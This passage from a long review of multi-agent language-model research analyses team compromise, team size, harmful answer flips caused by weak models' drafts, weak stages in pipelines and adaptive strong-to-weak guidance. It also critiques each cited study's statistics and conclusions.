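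Even the strong correlations don't show that compromise caused the loss. Gemini labelled only turns in which someone discussed a disagreement with the expert. If the other members start with rankings very different from the expert's, the team has more to compromise about and further to go to match the expert, so compromise and loss would rise together. The analysis also combines three kinds of team. If one model both compromises more and ranks items worse, that alone could produce a correlation.

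An experiment could start every team from the same rankings and change only whether its members may compromise. The expert-naming prompt came close to this by including an instruction not to average, and the Moon error stayed at 25. Either the agents compromised anyway, as some seem to have done in the labelled conversations, or compromise wasn't the main reason for the loss.

Compromise is also a poor explanation for the benchmark results, because a multiple-choice question has no answer halfway between A and C in the way that a ranking has middle positions. On MATH-500, the loss came from pooling votes rather than from discussion. Where discussion itself does harm on questions with no middle answer, a more natural explanation is harmful flips, in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

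Averaging can also protect a team. When Pappu and El gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the survival tasks, the teams' results barely worsened.

### Does a larger team dilute expertise?

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents on the ranking tasks, with four rounds of discussion each. On all three tasks, larger teams fell further short of their expert, whether or not they were told which agent was the expert. The six correlations between team size and shortfall range from 0.32 to 0.59.

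Averaging would produce this effect if the non-experts shared the same mistakes. Suppose the expert puts an item in the right place, and each of the other *n* − 1 members puts it *d* places too high. A plain average is then wrong by

*d* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

places. That is half of *d* in a team of two, three quarters in a team of four and seven eighths in a team of eight. If the others' mistakes were independent, and too high as often as too low, they would partly cancel. The typical error of the average would then fall from 0.50 to 0.33 of a single non-expert's error as the team grew from two to eight. A larger team is therefore worse only if its members' mistakes are similar, which is likely when they are copies of the same model and lack the same information.

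The way the team gave its answer could also explain part of the effect. In the first version of the paper, one randomly chosen member reported what it believed to be the consensus, so the chance that the expert reported the answer fell from one in two to one in eight as the team grew. The latest version describes a majority vote instead, but its correlations with team size are identical, so they probably still come from the earlier procedure.

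The choice of who reports the team's answer could make larger teams fall further short of their expert even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose the expert's ranking has an error of 15, each other member's has an error of 28.5, and a member chosen at random reports its own ranking. The expected error is then 21.8 for two agents, 25.1 for four and 26.8 for eight. The figure for four agents is close to the result of the Moon experiment. This is an extreme case, because the members were supposed to report a consensus, but it shows that a growing shortfall isn't proof of growing pressure to compromise. The expert also makes a smaller share of the contributions in a larger team, one in eight with eight agents compared with one in two with two.

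More agents don't have to make a team worse when all of them are equally good. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted a formula for the effective size of a team, meaning the number of independent agents it is worth. For copies of Qwen2.5-7B that read all of each other's answers, the formula is roughly

effective size = *N*/(1 + *c*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of agents and *c* is between 0.57 and 0.85, depending on the benchmark. However many agents join, the effective size can't exceed 1/*c*, or about 1.2 to 1.8 agents. Extra copies therefore add very little, but in this formula they never subtract anything. A team loses an expert's advantage only if it had an expert to begin with.

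### Is training to be agreeable the cause?

Like Wynn and colleagues, Pappu and colleagues suspect that training on human approval has made models too eager to accommodate others. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational and that they didn't compare trained models with untrained ones. The evidence is arguably weaker than they acknowledge, because the study links compromise to poor results but doesn't link the training to compromise, since it never varied the amount of such training in a controlled way.

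*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) made the missing comparison for harmful flips. It tested base models, trained only to predict text, against versions trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences, in four model families including Llama and Mistral. Both versions answered questions they knew well after reading messages from other models that all argued for the same wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model gave up its correct answer at least as often as the trained one. For Qwen, under one way of presenting the messages, the base model did so 92.0% of the time and the trained one 37.9%.

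Preference training is thus unlikely to be the main source of harmful flips in these models, and in some cases it seems to reduce them. The training could still encourage models to propose a middle position in a long discussion, which is a different behaviour. Testing this would require running the ranking tasks with base models, which may not be able to hold a useful discussion.

### Teams that beat their best member

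*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, shows that the shortfall isn't inevitable. Its teams worked out in advance how to run their discussions. The mathematics and physics team consisted of OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After the team attempted 15 practice problems, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed new procedures, such as having each member check one specific step of another's reasoning. The team kept ten procedures, ran all of them on every new problem, and had o3-mini pick one of the answers.

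A second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, did the same for knowledge and logic questions. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks for the first team and three for the second:

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 47.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 52.7% | 70.2% |
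| Ten answers from the best member, then a vote | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| Best member playing every role | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Team with learned procedures | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| At-least-one-correct score | 59.0% | 79.6% |

The mathematics and physics team beat even the at-least-one-correct score, which is possible because a discussion can produce answers that no member gave alone. On one competition problem, all three members were wrong at first. o3-mini had found the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction.

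Ordinary debate also beat the best member by about 4 points on average in both sets of benchmarks. But a single answer from one model is an easy baseline for a system that does much more work. In a stricter comparison, the best model plays every role in the learned procedures, at about the same total cost. The mathematics and physics team still beat that baseline by 8 points, but the knowledge and logic team led by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance on 275 questions.

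Pappu and Suzgun think the difference depends on how easily a team can recognise correct reasoning. They showed ten outside models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the models picked the right one. The more often they did so on a benchmark, the more the team tended to gain over its best member, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Eight benchmarks split between two different teams are not much evidence, but the idea would also explain the survival tasks, where a member can't check whether a heating unit belongs in 8th place or 13th the way it can check a disputed calculation.

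## What happens when one stage of a pipeline runs on a weaker model?

A weaker model in a pipeline can do damage through the work it passes on or, if it comes last, by changing the work it receives. Gong and colleagues studied a pipeline in which a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, came first and wrote drafts that included its reasoning. Five models took the downstream role: GPT-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus.

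The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD requires writing a database query, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages. Each downstream model answered every question with and without the draft, and with and without its own evidence.

### Why a message should never hurt

The value of a message, meaning its effect on the downstream model's accuracy, can't be negative on average for a reader that is free to ignore it and judges its reliability correctly. Such a reader picks the answer *a* that is most likely to be correct given the message *m*. One of its options is always the answer it would have given anyway, so

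Σₘ P(*m*) × maxₐ P(*a* correct | *m*) ≥ maxₐ Σₘ P(*m*) × P(*a* correct | *m*)

The left side is the reader's accuracy when it can choose a different answer for each message, and the right side is its accuracy when it has to give the same answer for every message.

The inequality holds only for the average. A model that sensibly trusts a usually reliable source will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Such changes alone therefore don't show that the model reads badly, but a negative average effect does.

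These are the scores of GPT-4o-mini as the downstream model, in percent:

| Benchmark | Neither | Draft only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 4.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| MuSiQue | 14.6 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 74.1 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 86.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |

The evidence raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 27 to 49 points when it had no draft, but with a draft it added only about 9 points on BIRD and less than 2 on the other benchmarks. The model thus relied almost entirely on the draft when it had one. This did no harm where the drafts were better than its own answers, but on HotpotQA the draft lowered its score by 5.7 points.

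With evidence available, the draft significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations of downstream model and benchmark, excluding DROP, and significantly raised it in four. Its average effect on accuracy was −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3), so its benefits and harms nearly cancelled out.

### How often the draft displaced a correct answer

Gong and colleagues counted a question as solvable for a model if the model answered it correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs. Of the 2,667 such cases across all models and benchmarks, the models got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the draft. The error rate was highest for Kimi on BIRD, at 24 of 75 (32%), and lowest for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 1 of 67. The researchers could check the draft question by question for 279 of the errors, and 250 of those followed a wrong draft.

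They then examined 82 harmful flips, nearly all from HotpotQA. Of these, 77 (94%) were answer substitutions, meaning the downstream model's new answer matched the wrong answer in the draft. One MuSiQue question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The passages mentioned a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010, and DeepSeek on its own correctly answered 2010. After reading a draft that said 2005, it quoted only the league win and answered 2005.

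A matching answer doesn't prove copying, because two models can independently make the same tempting mistake. To test this, Gong and colleagues kept the evidence the same and had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, rewrite each draft to reach the opposite conclusion. A right draft became wrong and a wrong one became right. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores:

| Benchmark | Original draft | No draft | Original draft shown | Reversed draft shown |
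|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right (100 questions) | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA | Wrong (100) | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue | Right (90) | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| MuSiQue | Wrong (70) | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Right (104) | 54.0 | 82.7 | 10.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wrong (16) | 17.1 | 18.5 | 64.5 |

When Qwen3.7-Max turned right drafts into wrong ones, GPT-4o-mini scored far lower with them than with no draft. On HotpotQA, it lost 33.8 points compared with having only the evidence. A shared tendency to make the same mistakes can't explain this, because the rewriting introduced the mistakes. The gains from corrected drafts are harder to interpret, because Qwen3.7-Max may have improved the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark tested, accuracy rose when the new conclusion was right and fell when it was wrong.

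A stricter version changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, which left correct reasoning in front of a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini gave up its correct answer on 22 of the 162 questions it had solved alone, DeepSeek on 23 of 169 and Kimi on 5 of 174. Almost none of these flips were on BIRD. The stated answer therefore has some influence by itself, but supporting reasoning makes a wrong draft much more harmful. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a stronger effect of the same kind. A model given correct working that ended in a wrong answer followed that answer in 63% of 500 trials.

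### Other explanations for the lost answers

Gong and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often a downstream model was misled by a wrong draft when they changed the source named in the prompt. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 64 HotpotQA questions that it could solve but for which the draft was wrong. It answered 17 incorrectly when the prompt credited the draft to a teammate, 16 when it credited an unverified tool and 18 when it named no source. Without a draft, the model answered only one incorrectly. An instruction to put the evidence first also made no detectable difference.

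A second possibility is that models change their answers whenever they get another attempt, as GPT-4o often did in the experiments of Hao and colleagues. To test this, Gong and colleagues gave the downstream model the same review step but replaced the draft with a placeholder. Among the HotpotQA questions with a wrong draft, GPT-4o-mini answered 34 correctly with the placeholder but incorrectly with the draft, and five correctly with the draft but incorrectly with the placeholder.

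Wrong drafts still misled the model when it answered from the evidence before seeing the draft, so the harm isn't just a result of reading the draft first. Scoring errors didn't account for all of the harm either. More careful scoring of yes-or-no answers reduced the number of flips but didn't eliminate them.

These controls, and the partial recovery when wrong drafts were removed, are good evidence that the content of the draft causes the harm, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced similar flips to layers 14 to 18 of the models they examined. The damage came mainly from attention, which carries information from one place in the text to another. This would be consistent with the model copying from the message, although their messages came from several agents that agreed with each other.

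### Do stronger downstream models resist better?

When GPT-4o-mini read drafts written by the same model, it lost 48 of the 437 answers it could get right alone (11.0%). The four stronger models lost 249 of 2,230 (11.2%), so by this measure they were no less likely to lose a correct answer. Leaving out DeepSeek, which was only slightly stronger than GPT-4o-mini on these benchmarks, doesn't change the rate.

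They also gained less from the drafts. These are the numbers of answers on the four benchmarks other than DROP, which together have 630 questions:

| Downstream model | Correct without the draft | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 361 | 43 | 74 | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 | 72 | +22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 | 27 | −49 |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 | 12 | −42 |
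| Qwen3.6-Plus | 497 | 51 | 17 | −34 |

The three clearly stronger models scored 5 to 8 percentage points lower than they did alone. This is more direct evidence than the debate results that a weak model can degrade a stronger one, because there was no vote and the downstream model gave the final answer. On DROP, where 82% of the drafts were right, the draft raised Kimi's accuracy by 7.5 points and barely changed the accuracy of GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

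Despite their equal loss rates, models can differ in how likely they are to lose a correct answer when given a wrong draft. As in debate, a stronger model has more correct answers to lose, because it can solve more of the questions that come with a wrong draft. On BIRD, 92 of the 150 questions had a wrong draft and 58 had a right one. GPT-4o-mini could solve only 17 of the 92, and it lost 11 of those (65%). Qwen3.6-Plus could solve 96 of the 150, so at least 38 of the questions it could solve had a wrong draft. It lost 16 answers in total, so it lost at most 42% of its correct answers on questions with a wrong draft.

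The source-label test on HotpotQA directly measured how often models gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong draft. When the prompt credited the draft to a teammate, GPT-4o-mini lost 27% of its correct answers, DeepSeek 16% and Kimi 4%. Kimi's figure may be too low. In the main experiment, it lost 19 correct answers on HotpotQA, which had 100 wrong drafts. If nine in ten of those losses followed a wrong draft, as they did overall, its rate there was at least 17%. On MuSiQue, Kimi followed the wrong draft in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 of 9 for GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models seem to resist wrong drafts better on some tasks, but not enough to offset having more correct answers to lose.

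### What a stronger upstream model changed

Gong and colleagues also kept GPT-4o-mini as the downstream model and replaced the model that wrote the drafts. On HotpotQA, the value of the draft rose from −5.7 points when GPT-4o-mini wrote it to +2.3 with GPT-5.4, +1.0 with Kimi and +4.4 with Qwen-Plus. On MuSiQue, it rose from 7.7 points to between 16 and 29.

Accuracy can't fully explain why some drafts helped more than others. On MuSiQue, Kimi's drafts were right 46% of the time and Qwen-Plus's 38%, yet both were more useful than GPT-4o-mini's, which were right 56% of the time. Kimi's drafts had about four times as much reasoning, and a wrong draft could contain helpful steps. In 22 cases a wrong draft from Kimi improved GPT-4o-mini's answer, and in 86% of those the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

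Kimi's wrong drafts lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that GPT-4o-mini could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the 69 that it couldn't. A draft with a wrong answer can therefore still be worth sending if the model reading it is weak enough to need the reasoning.

In all these tests, the downstream model had better evidence than real pipelines often provide. It may be worse off if it sees only another model's report. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had leading coding agents search files containing false information. The agents accepted the falsehood in 20 to 75 of 180 cases when a weaker model read the files, but in at most one when an equally strong model did.

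### When the weaker model comes last

A weak model in the last stage can undo good work from earlier ones. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a pipeline with three stages. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works on it, and a critic reviews it and gives the final answer. The strongest model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the weaker ones. The benchmarks were PythonIO (127 programming questions), AGIEval (263 questions from standardised tests) and LogiQA (283 logic questions). In the simple version of the pipeline, each stage passed on only the question and its current answer:

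| Planner, executor, critic | PythonIO | AGIEval | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone, no pipeline | 99.2% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2% | 91.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2% | 91.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99.2% | 81.4% | 79.6% |

On PythonIO, using GPT-4o as the critic lowered the pipeline's score by 27.5 points, to near the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone, so the two strong earlier stages added almost nothing. Weaker models in those stages did no harm when Gemini ran the last one. The pattern was reversed on AGIEval, where using GPT-4o as the critic lowered the score by less than a point, while using GPT-4o and Claude in the first two stages lowered it by about 10. Where a weak model does the most damage therefore depends on the task.

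Barrak also tested a version in which each stage passes on its answer in a checked, consistent format. With GPT-4o as the critic, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 71.7% to 98.4%. Barrak credits the structured handoff, but planners also did much better, and they receive no handoff. Claude answered 96% of PythonIO questions correctly as a planner, compared with 54% in the single-model test, and GPT-4o answered 89%, compared with 69%. Some other difference, probably in the prompts, must have helped the models answer. GPT-4o may have seemed weak as a critic partly because of how the simple pipeline asked for its answer.

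### Replacing one role at a time

Longer pipelines divide the work, so a later stage may be unable to do its job without the earlier ones. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated software company based on *MetaGPT* (2023), a framework that gives agents job roles and a standard procedure. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect designed the system, a project manager planned the work, an engineer wrote the code, and a tester looked for faults. The engineer and the tester could go back and forth for up to five rounds.

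The task was to program the game Snake. Xu and colleagues checked six functions of the finished game, each worth one sixth of the completion rate. With Alibaba's Qwen Plus in every role, the team completed all six functions in every run. Xu and colleagues then gave one role at a time to Qwen1.5-32B, a weaker and older model, and ran each team about ten times.

Using a weaker model as the engineer reduced the completion rate to zero. The team still wrote a lot of code relative to the amount of text it generated, so measuring output per unit of work would not have revealed the failure. A weaker architect significantly lowered completion and raised costs. A weaker product manager or project manager also made the result worse, but neither caused the project to fail completely.

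The tester was an exception on cost. A weak tester missed faults and lowered the completion rate, but it also sent less work back to the engineer, so the team spent less and produced more code relative to the amount of text it generated. On cost alone, a weak tester could easily look like an improvement.

### Do the effects of several weak roles multiply?

Xu and colleagues found that a second, milder weakness in a team did further harm, contrary to the saying that a team is only as strong as its weakest link. They gave the weak model first to the product manager, then also to the architect, the project manager, the engineer and finally the tester. Apart from one measurement of efficiency, each team with several weak roles did worse than a team with any one of those weaknesses alone.

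They propose that the effects multiply. Let P(*i*) be the team's performance when only role *i* is weak, as a fraction of the all-strong team's performance. The predicted performance with several weak roles is then

P(team) = P(1) × P(2) × … × P(*k*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak product manager alone reduces completion to 0.8 of the original and a weak architect alone to 0.7. The weakest-link rule predicts 0.7 for a team with both, while multiplication predicts 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Adding a weak engineer brings in the value that Xu and colleagues measured, P(engineer) = 0, so the prediction becomes

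0.8 × 0.7 × 0 = 0

and no improvement in the other roles can raise it.

A natural guess is that the probabilities of a required feature surviving each stage multiply. If it survives the first stage with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7, and the two are independent, it survives both with probability 0.56. This rule would fail if a later stage could repair earlier mistakes. It would also overestimate the combined loss if two weak stages tended to lose the same features.

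For the completion rate, only two of the five teams provide a useful test of the multiplication rule. The team with one weak role can't test it because that team's result is one of the factors being multiplied. The teams with a weak engineer can't distinguish it from the weakest-link rule because both predict zero. The other two teams, one with two weak roles and one with three, count against the weakest-link rule, but they can hardly distinguish multiplying from adding up the losses. In the invented example, adding the losses predicts 0.50 instead of 0.56. If completion varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the difference between those predictions.

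The efficiency results are a better test because no factor is zero. In the one exception, efficiency rose when the tester also became weak, which multiplication predicts and the weakest-link rule doesn't. Xu and colleagues report similar results with other pairs of models, but always on the same small game, Snake. Qwen Plus alone already completed most of it, since the best single model reached 95%. Each role's importance could be quite different in a project with unclear requirements or a difficult architecture. A zero for the engineer may also mean only that Qwen1.5-32B couldn't program Snake, in which case a slightly better model would give a much higher value.

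### Roles in which a weaker model costs little

Some pipelines lose little accuracy when one stage runs on a weaker model. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which one model, the orchestrator, planned the work and delegated parts of it to sub-agents that searched the web, ran code and read files. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need such tools, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0% with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion. The gap was this small only when the orchestrator reasoned at length before acting. Otherwise, the pipeline scored 7.9% with the smaller sub-agents and 13.3% with the larger ones.

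*Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a similar result for search tasks in a system trained by reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model checked the work, while 3-billion-parameter models searched and answered. Performance stayed nearly the same as with the larger model in all three roles, and the cost fell by 42%. But *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found a large loss in a preliminary test on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult web research. Centrally coordinated mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams that used only the strong model.

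Which roles use the weaker model may explain part of this disagreement. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for the best model and prompt for each role, based on feedback from the whole system. The resulting mixed team averaged 70.4 on five benchmarks and cost 85% less to run than a team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro with optimised prompts in every role, which averaged 69.8. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an optimised prompt scored 68.3 at about the same cost as the mixed team.

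## Why can a strong model's guidance fail a weaker partner, and does adapting it help?

Correct advice helps only if the model receiving it can use it to reach a correct answer. Wang and colleagues studied this with pairs in which one model guided and the other solved the problem. The strong guides were GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The weak solvers were Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about half a billion and one billion parameters, very small even by 2024 standards.

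The pairs worked on 50 maths problems from GSM8K, 50 short Python tasks from MBPP, and 20 routing problems, in which vehicles with limited capacity must serve a set of customers. In maths, the guide outlined the reasoning, and the solver filled in the steps and calculated the answer. In programming, the guide outlined the program in annotated pseudocode, and the solver wrote the code. In routing, one model proposed routes and the other checked them over several rounds. The routing score measures how close the routes came to the best possible ones, not the share of problems solved.

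### Pairs that scored below two weak models

The rows are grouped by solver, and all scores are percentages:

| Guide | Solver | GSM8K | MBPP | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 74.0 | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude | Claude | 84.0 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 46.0 | 20.0 | 66.8 |
| Claude | Qwen | 48.0 | 22.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 58.0 | 26.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | Llama | 48.0 | 50.0 | 62.8 |
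| Claude | Llama | 38.0 | 54.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama | Llama | 46.0 | 54.0 | 69.2 |

A weak solver seemed to do better with a copy of itself as its guide than with GPT-4o or Claude. The pairs of two weak models averaged 52.0% on GSM8K, 40.0% on MBPP and 69.3% on routing, compared with 45.0%, 36.5% and 65.0% for the strong–weak pairs.

These gaps are small given how few problems were tested. Each GSM8K or MBPP problem is worth 2 points, so the largest gap, between GPT-4o guiding Qwen and Qwen guiding Qwen on GSM8K, is six problems, or less than two standard errors. The averages differ by 7.0 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MBPP, and each difference has a standard error of about 6 points if we treat all the answers as independent.

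The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. The table gives 12 comparisons between a strong guide and a weak one with the same solver and task. The strong guide did worse in ten, equally well in one and better in one. But the comparisons aren't independent. Every pair in a task worked on the same problems, and each weak–weak score appears in two comparisons, so one lucky run by the two Qwens would make both strong guides look worse.

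It is also unclear which weak models produced these results, because Wang and colleagues attribute the same averages first to Qwen-2.5-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B and later to the two smaller models in the table.

The harm from a weak solver is much clearer. Every strong–weak pair scored at least 26 points lower than two copies of GPT-4o on GSM8K, and at least 20 points lower on MBPP. Two copies of GPT-4o are the nearest substitute here for GPT-4o working alone, so letting GPT-4o write the answers would probably have worked far better.

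In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems in which a planner directs an executor that uses tools, a weak executor did better with a stronger planner. The system scored about 30% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, and about 50% when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it as the planner. A weak planner also hurt performance more than a weak executor did, which counts against Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker model's ability to absorb information limits performance. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash is far more capable than a model with a billion parameters, so a solver may need some minimum ability before good advice helps.

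### Does strong guidance overload a weak model?

Wang and colleagues attribute their result to "cognitive overload". Strong models write complex chains of reasoning, and weak models ignore, oversimplify or misread the important parts. A weak guide writes simpler reasoning that a weak solver can follow.

One example is a rectangle whose length is 8 cm and whose width is 3 cm less. Two strong models correctly calculate an area of 40 square centimetres. The weak solver gets 25 with a strong guide and 64 with a weak one. Both answers are wrong, so the example shows a weak model failing to follow clear instructions, but not that a weak guide works any better.

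The explanation makes a prediction that other experiments can check. If a strong model's ordinary writing overloads a weak reader, then giving the reader more of it should eventually lower its accuracy. Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, gave small models the opening part of a solution by Llama-3.3-70B, without simplifying it, and had them write their own full answers. One of the small models was Llama-3.2-1B, the same weak model as in the pairs above. These are some of the results on 776 GSM8K questions:

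| Share of the strong model's solution shown | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 57.7% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |

The smallest model's accuracy rose at every step, so there is no sign of overload. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found the same pattern in models that differ only in scale. Every model's accuracy rose smoothly with the level of hinting, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model.

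Dong and colleagues' results do support the milder claim that weak models benefit less from good help. The strong model scored 98.0%. When given 90% of its solution, the two larger readers closed about 80% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and that score, while Llama-3.2-1B closed only 60%. Even with this help, Llama-3.2-1B scored slightly lower than the 3-billion-parameter model did without any. This is a poor result, since little of a school maths problem is left to work out once most of the solution is given.

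The guided pairs may have done so badly because an outline describes what to do but leaves the calculations to the solver, whereas the first 90% of a solution contains most of the calculations. On programming tasks, Dong and colleagues found that hints shorter than about 40% of the strong model's response gave the 3-billion-parameter model no reliable gain, while longer ones gave a large gain. A weak model may therefore fail with a strong model's outline because too much work remains, even if it interprets every line correctly.

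Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether part of a stronger model's reasoning helps a weaker model solve problems it usually fails. They chose maths problems that the weaker model solved at most once in eight attempts, then inserted the first 20% to 80% of the stronger model's correct reasoning at the start of the weaker model's own. On the problems that all ten models found this hard, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 3.0% with this help, and one with 32 billion solved 9.2%, the highest of the ten. Larger models thus also have difficulty using a stronger model's reasoning.

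The rates were higher, at 19.7% to 35.0%, when each model had its own set of hard problems. Much of this success came from messages that revealed the answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 28.4% of its problems, but 25.6% of the messages it received already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer they had been shown and gave a wrong one instead.

Li and Goyal suggest a cause other than overload: developers train these models to reason alone, so the models get little practice in continuing another model's text. Further training by trial and error on maths problems raised the use of guidance by 8 to 9 points in two small models, which fits this account. The gain doesn't rule out overload, because the training also made the models somewhat better at maths.

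The number of steps alone is unlikely to be the cause. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of simple logical deductions, and most of them, including most of the small ones, still succeeded at 128 steps. But the chains contained no distractions, and most of the small models were several times larger than Llama-3.2-1B.

### How the adaptive guidance works

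To prevent overload, Wang and colleagues fit the amount of guidance to signs of confusion in the weak model's replies. Their system goes through these steps:

1. It finds the three stored solutions whose problems have the most distinctive words in common with the new problem, and gives them to the weak model.
2. The weak model writes a reply.
3. The system scores the reply for signs of confusion.
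4. The strong model sends light, moderate or intensive guidance, depending on the score.
5. The strong model checks whether the reply solves the problem. If it doesn't, the weak model tries again, up to a maximum number of rounds.
6. If the strong model approves the reply, the system stores the problem, the steps and the answer for later use.

The version without retrieval leaves out the stored solutions. The confusion score has five parts, which the system weights differently for each kind of task:

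score = word variety + hedging + structure − coherence − relevance

Word variety is the entropy of the reply's words, −Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ *p*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the share of those words that are *w*. It is high when a reply uses many different words about equally often. Hedging is the number of words such as "maybe" and "possible". The structure part is lower when the reply has words that mark an orderly argument, such as "first" and "therefore". Coherence is higher when the reply connects its steps in ways typical of the task, and relevance is higher when the reply fits the problem and is neither too short nor too long.

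In the first round, the strong model gives light guidance if the score is 2.0 or less, only verifying, correcting and encouraging. If the score is above 2.0 and up to 3.5, it gives moderate guidance, with a diagnosis of the difficulty, a framework for the solution and some suggestions. If the score is above 3.5, it gives intensive guidance, breaking the problem into small subtasks and adding examples. Both thresholds fall by 0.2 in each later round, up to a total reduction of 0.6.

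In an example from Wang and colleagues, the weak model's first reply is "um, 8+3=11?" It scores 4.2, above the upper threshold of 3.5, so the strong model breaks the problem into detailed steps. The second reply scores 1.8. The thresholds have by then fallen to 1.8 and 3.3, so the reply just qualifies for light guidance, and the strong model only verifies it. If the answer is correct, the exchange ends and the solution goes into the store.

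The falling thresholds increase the strong model's involvement, although they are meant to reduce it as the weak model improves. A score of 1.9 would bring only light guidance in the first round but moderate guidance in the second. By the fourth round, any score above 1.4 brings at least moderate guidance.

The score is also a doubtful measure of understanding. Consider the short, correct reply "width is 5 area is 40". The word "is" makes up a third of it and the other four words a sixth each, so its word variety is

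−⅓ log₂ ⅓ − 4 × ⅙ log₂ ⅙ ≈ 2.25

A reply with 64 different words, each used once, would have a word variety of 6, which is already above the threshold for light guidance before the other parts of the score are added. A long, careful answer can therefore look more confused than a short, wrong one unless the other parts offset this. Wang and colleagues assume that higher entropy means less understanding, and the accuracy of the whole system can't show whether this is true.

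### What the guidance gained

These are the averages over the four strong–weak pairs, followed by the scores of uniform pairs for comparison:

| Method | GSM8K | MBPP | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive guidance | 45.0 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 51.0 | 43.5 | 66.6 |
| Adaptive guidance | 64.0 | 43.5 | 71.6 |
| Adaptive guidance with retrieval | 69.0 | 46.0 | 81.3 |
| Two weak models | 52.0 | 40.0 | 69.3 |
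| Two copies of a strong model | 79.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

On GSM8K, the adaptive system raised accuracy by 19 points. The standard error is about 5 points if the answers are independent, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly half of the total gain came from one pair, Claude and Llama, which rose from 38% to 74%. The other three pairs gained 12 to 14 points each.

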